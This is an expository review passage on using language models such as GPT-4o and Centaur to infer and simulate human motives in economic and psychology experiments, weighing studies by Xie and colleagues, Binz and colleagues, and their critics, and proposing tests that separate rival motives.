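Xie and colleagues studied seven roles. Six come from games described earlier: the dictator, the proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, the investor and trustee in the trust game, and a player in a public goods game. The seventh comes from the bomb risk game, which measures attitudes to risk. A player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns $1 for each, but one box hides a bomb, and opening it wipes out all the earnings. Someone who opens k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100, so the average earnings are

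k × (100 − k) / 100 dollars.

This average peaks at $25, when the player opens 50 boxes. Opening 30 boxes earns $21 on average but cuts the risk of losing everything from 50% to 30%, so choosing fewer than 50 is a sign of caution.

The human data came from MobLab, a company whose platform runs economic games in classrooms. The data cover the first-round choices of 68,779 people from 58 countries, most of them college students. Yuan, one of the four researchers, runs MobLab, and Jackson and Mei advise the company and own stakes in it.

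For each possible choice, the researchers looked for a behavioural code, a system prompt that makes GPT-4o produce that choice. The search works like this:

1. GPT-4o receives the rules and a target, such as giving $0, and writes a system prompt beginning "You are". Its instructions tell it not to mention the game or directly imply the choice.
2. GPT-4o plays the game ten times with this system prompt, each time in a new session.
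3. If the most common choice isn't the target, GPT-4o learns what the choice was and revises the prompt, up to three times.
4. The researchers repeat the search five times for every target and keep every prompt, including those that missed.

In one search for a prompt that would make GPT-4o give $0, the first prompt described a strategic decision-maker who always seeks the greatest personal benefit. With that prompt, GPT-4o often gave $1. It then rewrote the prompt to describe "an uncompromising negotiator", and the gift fell to $0.

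The searches produced 10,696 codes, including 1,892 for the dictator game. If the targets in that game were all the whole-dollar gifts from $0 to $100, there were 505 searches, averaging 3.7 codes out of a possible four. At least about three-quarters of them would have used all three revisions, so GPT-4o often failed to find a description that led to the exact amount in its first three attempts.

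Xie and colleagues then fitted a mixture of codes to the human choices in each role. In the dictator game, the Wasserstein distance fell from 25.58 with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" to 0.74 with the mixture. A random sample of 1,000 real choices scored 0.69, so there was almost no room for improvement. The fit was worst in the bomb risk game, at 4.78, compared with 0.90 for a sample of real choices. In five of the seven roles, a statistical test on rounded choices could not distinguish the mixture's choices from people's.

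### From codes to motives

To find out which words mattered, the researchers used the 50 most important keywords in each role's codes to predict GPT-4o's average choice under each code. The keywords explained 39% to 67% of the variance. In the dictator game, "generous" and "goodwill" were associated with larger gifts, and "retain" and "self" with smaller ones. In the trust game, investors sent less when the code contained "cautious" and more when it contained "maximize".

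The researchers also mapped all the codes. A separate model converted each code into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program reduced these lists to two dimensions, keeping similar codes close together. Codes for the investor and the bomb risk player overlapped, and risk came up often in both. Codes for the dictator, proposer and responder formed another group, concerned with fairness and sharing. Public goods codes lay between these two groups.

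Xie and colleagues used this map to describe whole populations. For each of five groups from Engel's review, they fitted a mixture of codes to the group's gifts in the dictator game and looked at where the most heavily weighted codes lay on the map. Students' codes clustered in a region that ChatGPT had labelled "Selfish Maximization Tactics", while non-students' codes leaned towards "Generous Resource Sharing" and "Diplomatic Fairness Strategy". Selfish codes were also prominent for high-income and middle-income countries, but those for small-scale societies such as the Hadza and the Tsimane leaned towards fairness.

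As a check, the researchers gave the codes to Llama 3.1 70B. Codes that led GPT-4o to choose higher amounts generally had the same effect on Llama, and the correlations were statistically significant.

Xie and colleagues give three reasons to expect insight into people from these results:

- Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and so may have absorbed how motives and behaviour go together.
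- The keywords match motives that researchers had already proposed for these games.
- The codes group the games in a way that makes intuitive sense.

Xie and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that motives and behaviour are related in the model as they are in people. In the published abstract, they call their method a step towards inferring motives and say it can help show what a game "might induce people to think about". Hindi (2025) was less careful in a University of Michigan news item, presenting the study as research on how models can reveal "the hidden motivations behind human decision-making".

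### Many motives for one act

Someone who gives half of $100 to a stranger may care about the stranger, dislike unequal shares, follow a rule learned in childhood, or fear looking greedy. A prompt describing any of these motives could make GPT-4o give $50, so a prompt that works doesn't show which motive leads people to give.

Fitting a mixture doesn't solve this problem. The dictator game has 101 possible gifts, so the human data supply at most 101 numbers, while the mixture has 1,892 weights. Many different weightings can fit equally well. To choose one, the researchers minimise

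W(P, Q_w) + 3‖w‖,

where P is the distribution of human gifts, Q_w is the distribution that the mixture produces and w is the list of weights. If ‖w‖ has its usual meaning, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, this penalty favours spreading the weight evenly. Suppose ten codes all lead to a gift of $50, nine of them about fairness and one about fear of looking greedy. If gifts of $50 need 40% of the weight, each code gets 4%, which makes 36% for fairness and 4% for fear. The ratio of nine to one comes entirely from how often GPT-4o wrote about each motive.

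The descriptions of populations have the same weakness. The method uses no information about students except how much they gave. Because students gave less, the mixture needs codes that produce small gifts, and GPT-4o usually describes those codes as selfish. Two populations that gave the same amounts for different reasons would receive the same codes.

Xie and colleagues' best defence is a comparison with revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. Economists fit a utility function to a shopper's purchases without claiming that the shopper calculates utility, and often more than one function fits. By that standard, a mixture of codes is a legitimate summary of behaviour, written in ordinary language.

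Revealed preference is informative because people's choices can contradict it. If a shopper picks apples over pears on Monday and pears over apples on Tuesday, at the same prices and with the same budget, those choices contradict any fixed strict preference between them. The search for codes can't fail in this way, because it looks for a code for every possible choice and the researchers fit new weights in every game. To make a comparable claim, they would have to use the same codes and weights for the same people in several games. Jackson and colleagues' later predictions of individuals' choices across game roles come closer to doing this.

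### Moving the codes between games

Xie and colleagues did run one test that the codes could have failed. They used the mixture of codes fitted to one role to simulate another, without refitting. In 36 of the 42 combinations, this mixture produced behaviour closer to people's than the default prompt did.

This supports the idea that the codes capture something more general than one game, but it fits poorly with the map. If nearby games share motives, codes should carry over best between them. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from human choices (lower is better) for the five roles in the two tight groups.

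| Role simulated | Default prompt | Codes from neighbours on the map | Best codes from any other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb risk | 26.99 | Investor 22.41 | Dictator 9.49 |
| Investor | 42.78 | Bomb risk 19.25 | Dictator 8.49 |
| Dictator | 25.58 | Proposer 22.41, responder 11.89 | Trustee 5.67 |
| Proposer | 11.95 | Dictator 17.94, responder 10.63 | Public goods 7.28 |
| Responder | 32.53 | Dictator 12.77, proposer 9.37 | Bomb risk 5.63 |

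The best codes for a game never came from a similar game. Investor codes were the worst of all for the bomb risk game, although both sets of codes are about risk. But dictator codes worked well for the trustee and trustee codes worked well for the dictator, which makes sense because both players decide how much of a sum to hand over and gain nothing by doing so.

However, as in Kitadai and colleagues' study, varied prompts may match people's answers more closely simply because they spread the model's answers out. That could explain why dictator codes work for a game about bombs. This possibility also makes the result of 36 out of 42 weaker evidence that the codes describe motives.

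The map may partly reflect the rules of the games. GPT-4o read the rules before writing each code, so codes for two games about risk would resemble each other even if people played them for unrelated reasons. Xie and colleagues point out that some of the trustee codes lie apart from the rest, probably because they use the language of investment and finance.

### The model as author and actor

GPT-4o both writes the motives and acts on them. The search gives it the rules and a list of possible choices, but no human data. The researchers use human data only later, to set the weights. GPT-4o would therefore have linked selfishness with giving nothing even if nobody had ever played the game.

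The search finds a description that GPT-4o associates with a choice. That association probably reflects common beliefs about motives, and those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose most people who refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game do so because they misunderstand the rules. If most writers attribute such refusals to a sense of fairness, GPT-4o will probably write codes about fairness, the codes will work, and the mixture will match people's choices.

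The public goods codes suggest that this danger is real. Researchers have long asked whether people contribute out of kindness or because they are confused about the incentives, and Xie and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Andreoni whose title asks this question. Na and colleagues' procedure also selected understanding of the rules as one of its two features for these games. Yet none of the top 50 keywords in the public goods codes refers to confusion or misunderstanding. Asking for a prompt that starts with "You are" may have led GPT-4o to describe character and goals instead of mistakes.

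Some codes barely describe a motive. The revised code for giving $0 contains the phrase "opting to retain everything possible rather than distributing it", which is close to an instruction to give nothing, despite the request that codes not imply the choice.

One defence of the method is that common beliefs about motives rest on long experience, and people could hardly live together if those beliefs were usually wrong. The check on Llama also shows that the codes don't depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but Llama was trained on similar text and may reproduce the same beliefs. Xie and colleagues justify their method by noting that people's own accounts of their motives are often confused and biased, but language models are trained partly on such accounts.

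### What the keywords and the theories add

The regression on keywords predicts GPT-4o's choices, not people's, so even a perfect fit would show only how GPT-4o responds to words such as "generous". With 50 keywords, some of the fit is also due to chance. Fifty meaningless words would explain about 14% of the variance among the 360 public goods codes, though less than 3% among the dictator codes.

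GPT-4o seems to respond to what the codes mean, which is mainly what Xie and colleagues wanted the regression to show. A search for prompts can end up with strings that work for no understandable reason, but here ordinary words predict a code's effect, and codes with similar meanings produce similar choices.

Agreement between the codes and existing theories is weaker evidence than it appears. Economists have published on these games for decades, and GPT-4o's training data probably includes much of what they wrote about fairness, generosity and risk. This is a form of training leakage in which the model reproduces explanations rather than results. When GPT-4o gives fairness as a reason to reject a low offer, it may be repeating this literature, so its answer can't count as independent support for the theories.

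A summary of the literature can still be useful. For a new game, GPT-4o could suggest motives that researchers have studied elsewhere, much as Manning and Horton drew their prompts from theory. The suggestions would be hypotheses about people that need testing like any others.

In a blog post, *Investigating human and LLM psychology* (2025), the economist Alvin Roth notes that researchers present these papers as studies of human behaviour, but that we can also read them as studies of the "psychology" of language models. The evidence is much stronger on the second reading, because Xie and colleagues ran a proper experiment on GPT-4o, in which they changed the prompt, held the game fixed and observed what the model did. They too see value in the method as a way to understand and direct AI, whether or not it explains people.

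### Centaur, a model trained on choices

One remedy might be a model such as Centaur, which learns from what people do as well as from what they write. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training changed only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model, and its only objective was to predict the participants' responses.

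For participants left out of its training, Centaur typically gave their actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in a familiar task with a new story, in a gambling task with three options instead of two, and in a test of logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately excluded from Psych-101.

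Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language" and see such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that an earlier version of their paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. He argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

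#### Removing or replacing the instructions

If Centaur predicts people because it has learned how they approach a task, it should do much worse when it doesn't know the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what participants saw and did.
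- They removed everything except the participants' choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

Without instructions, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models in all four tasks. Given only the earlier choices, it did so in two. When told to always answer J, it should have predicted people very badly, but it again beat the specialised models in all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

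Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu had reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a participant's choices. Someone who has pressed J eight times in a row may well press it again, and a model can predict this without any information about what J means. When they removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models in some tasks.

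The order to answer J is not a fully decisive test, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the record after the order showed them pressing other keys too. A sensible observer would also conclude that they were ignoring the order. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it uses them. But the tests show that a high score on this measure is poor evidence that Centaur has captured how people think about a task. Liu and Ding add that their results count against the current Centaur, not against the general approach.

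#### Human answers without human limits

Predicting someone's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than simulating a person's behaviour throughout a task. Namazova and colleagues therefore tested Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) by feeding its own choices back to it, so that each simulated participant faced the consequences of its earlier choices. Binz and colleagues had run such simulations for three tasks. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

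Other comparisons went less well. Critics told Science (2025) that Centaur recalls too many digits and reacts at superhuman speed. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), Centaur judged cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" morally equivalent to doing so "to shave him", although the one-letter change gives the act a different motive.

The Nautilus essay illustrates the problem with two clocks. A digital clock predicts where an analogue clock's hands will be at any hour, but someone who knew only this might wrongly expect the digital clock to tick. Checking the time more often would not reveal the difference. Similarly, testing Centaur on more choices may not show whether it makes them the way people do.

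#### Theories found without people

Centaur's supporters have since produced a stronger reply. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, used it to search for theories and then tested the theories on people. The simulated task was to choose between two products with up to five ratings each, some more reliable than others. The search began with two simple theories:

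- Take-The-Best looks at the most reliable rating on which the products differ and ignores the rest.
- Tallying counts how many ratings favour each product.

In each of 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, and Centaur simulated the answers of 25 participants per experiment. Another agent decided which theory had predicted better, and the system rewrote the weaker one.

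The best theory found in the search combines both kinds of rule. A person checks the ratings in order of reliability and stops if one difference is large enough compared with the others. If none is, the person adds up all the differences, giving more weight to more reliable ratings. In ten human experiments not used in the search, this theory's typical error in predicting the share of people who would choose a product was about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for Take-The-Best and 40 for Tallying.

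Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be less accurate when it is used to search for theories than when it is used to make estimates. If one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose product A and another predicts 30%, researchers can use Centaur to identify the better theory even if its figure is off by 15 points. Errors matter more once the remaining theories make similar predictions, so they recommend switching to human participants at that stage.

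This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can help find theories that hold for people. However, the evidence comes from one run on one kind of task, similar to those Centaur was trained on. Both starting theories also ignore the size of the differences between products, so they were easy to beat. Running the same search with an ordinary language model instead of Centaur would show how much the training on human choices contributed.

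The experiment also shows why good prediction doesn't settle how people decide. The same system had derived two other theories from people's answers in those ten experiments. Despite that advantage, their typical errors were about 13 points, almost the same as those of the theory from Centaur. In one of these two theories, people weigh and add up the ratings, with diminishing returns, whereas in the theory from Centaur they sometimes stop after one rating. Recording which ratings people look at could help to tell it apart from the Centaur theory, but predicting their choices barely does.

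### Auditing the reasons a model gives

Hullman and colleagues class plausible reasons from a simulated person as one form of heuristic validation. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, checked such reasons against those of real people. They showed 94 Indian women three ideas for a sunscreen. The women rated their likelihood of buying each one from 1 to 5 and explained why.

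A language model without access to the ratings scored each explanation on seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. Each kind scored 1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to buy and 0 if she didn't mention it. A statistical model that predicted her rating from only her background and the product was off by 0.86 points on average. Adding her reasons cut the error to 0.63.

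Pandey and Jajoo then had a language model guess the reasons from the same background information and put the guesses into the same statistical model. They ran this test on 30 of the harder cases.

| Reasons used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Real reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

Including the simulated reasons made the predictions worse. Most often, the model repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her, whereas a simulated respondent might list them as an attraction.

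The women's own reasons are an imperfect standard. The women wrote them after giving their ratings, so some may be justifications of a rating already chosen, which would also make those reasons good predictors of the rating. There are only 30 cases, and they are unusually hard. Still, the comparison with shuffled reasons is a useful check of whether a reason fits this person and this product or merely sounds like something people say.

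### Whose motives the codes describe

In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri warn that simulated participants may narrow research to what is easy to simulate, while researchers come to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. They call this an illusion of generalisability. Supporters hope that simulated participants will instead let researchers study more varied people and situations. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that models reflect the views of their engineers and of the people represented in their training data.

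Xie and colleagues' account of small-scale societies illustrates the risk. The gifts came from real members of groups such as the Hadza, but GPT-4o wrote the motives and ChatGPT named the region of the map "Diplomatic Fairness Strategy". If a Hadza player shares because of a custom that rarely appears in writing, the codes may not describe it. The mixture will still match the gifts, so the result will look like a finding about the Hadza even if it leaves out the custom.

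*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* replies that this criticism applies to models that replace participants, not to those that make it easier to study varied groups of people. A researcher could use the codes to draft interview questions and then ask Hadza players about their choices. This is reasonable because the players can reject every motive the model suggested.

### Separating rival motives

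To test a motive, researchers need a situation in which it leads to different behaviour from other possible motives. Three people who each give $50 in an ordinary $100 dictator game may have different motives, which two changes to the rules could reveal. In the first, the experimenter doubles every dollar given. In the second, the recipient never learns that anyone had money to share, and nobody else can see the choice.

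| Motive | Ordinary game | Gifts doubled | Choice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants equal payoffs | $50 | $33 | $50 |
| Follows the rule "give half" | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Fears looking greedy | $50 | $33 to $50 | $0 |

Prompts based on different motives could each fit the ordinary game perfectly, so new games are needed to tell the motives apart. If a player has $100 and gifts are doubled, for example, someone who wants equal payoffs would give $33.33, leaving both players with $66.67. Researchers should run the prompts in the new games first, to check that the model applies each motive correctly, and record the predictions before anyone plays. If people still give $50 when the choice is hidden, fear of looking greedy is a poor explanation, however well its prompt matched the original data.

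Researchers could also fit placebo codes, similar to Jackson and colleagues' placebo traits. GPT-4o would run the same search with descriptions of hobbies, using as many codes and revisions as before. In a harsher test, researchers would assign the motives at random and ask, for example, for a code that makes a generous person give nothing. GPT-4o might describe someone who believes that people only value what they have earned. If the search can make almost any motive produce almost any choice, finding a code for a motive gives little evidence about that motive.

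One model could write the codes and several others could play, including base models and models trained on human choices. Codes that work only for the model that wrote them would be suspect, especially since the features selected in Na and colleagues' study changed with the model. Agreement between models is still limited evidence when they all learned from the same books and websites.

The most direct way to test a motive is to change it in people. If students contribute to a public pot because they misunderstand the rules, a random half who receive extra training should contribute less than the rest. If they contribute because they expect others to, telling them that most people in earlier groups gave nothing should also lower contributions. A code can supply the prediction, but testing it requires comparing real people.

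Such experiments need many participants. If gifts have a standard deviation of $25, an 80% chance of detecting an average change of $5 requires about 390 people in each condition. A change in the rules can also affect more than one motive. Hiding a dictator's choice removes the fear of looking greedy, but it may also suggest that the experimenter expects selfish behaviour. Researchers therefore need several ways of changing the same motive, with different side effects.
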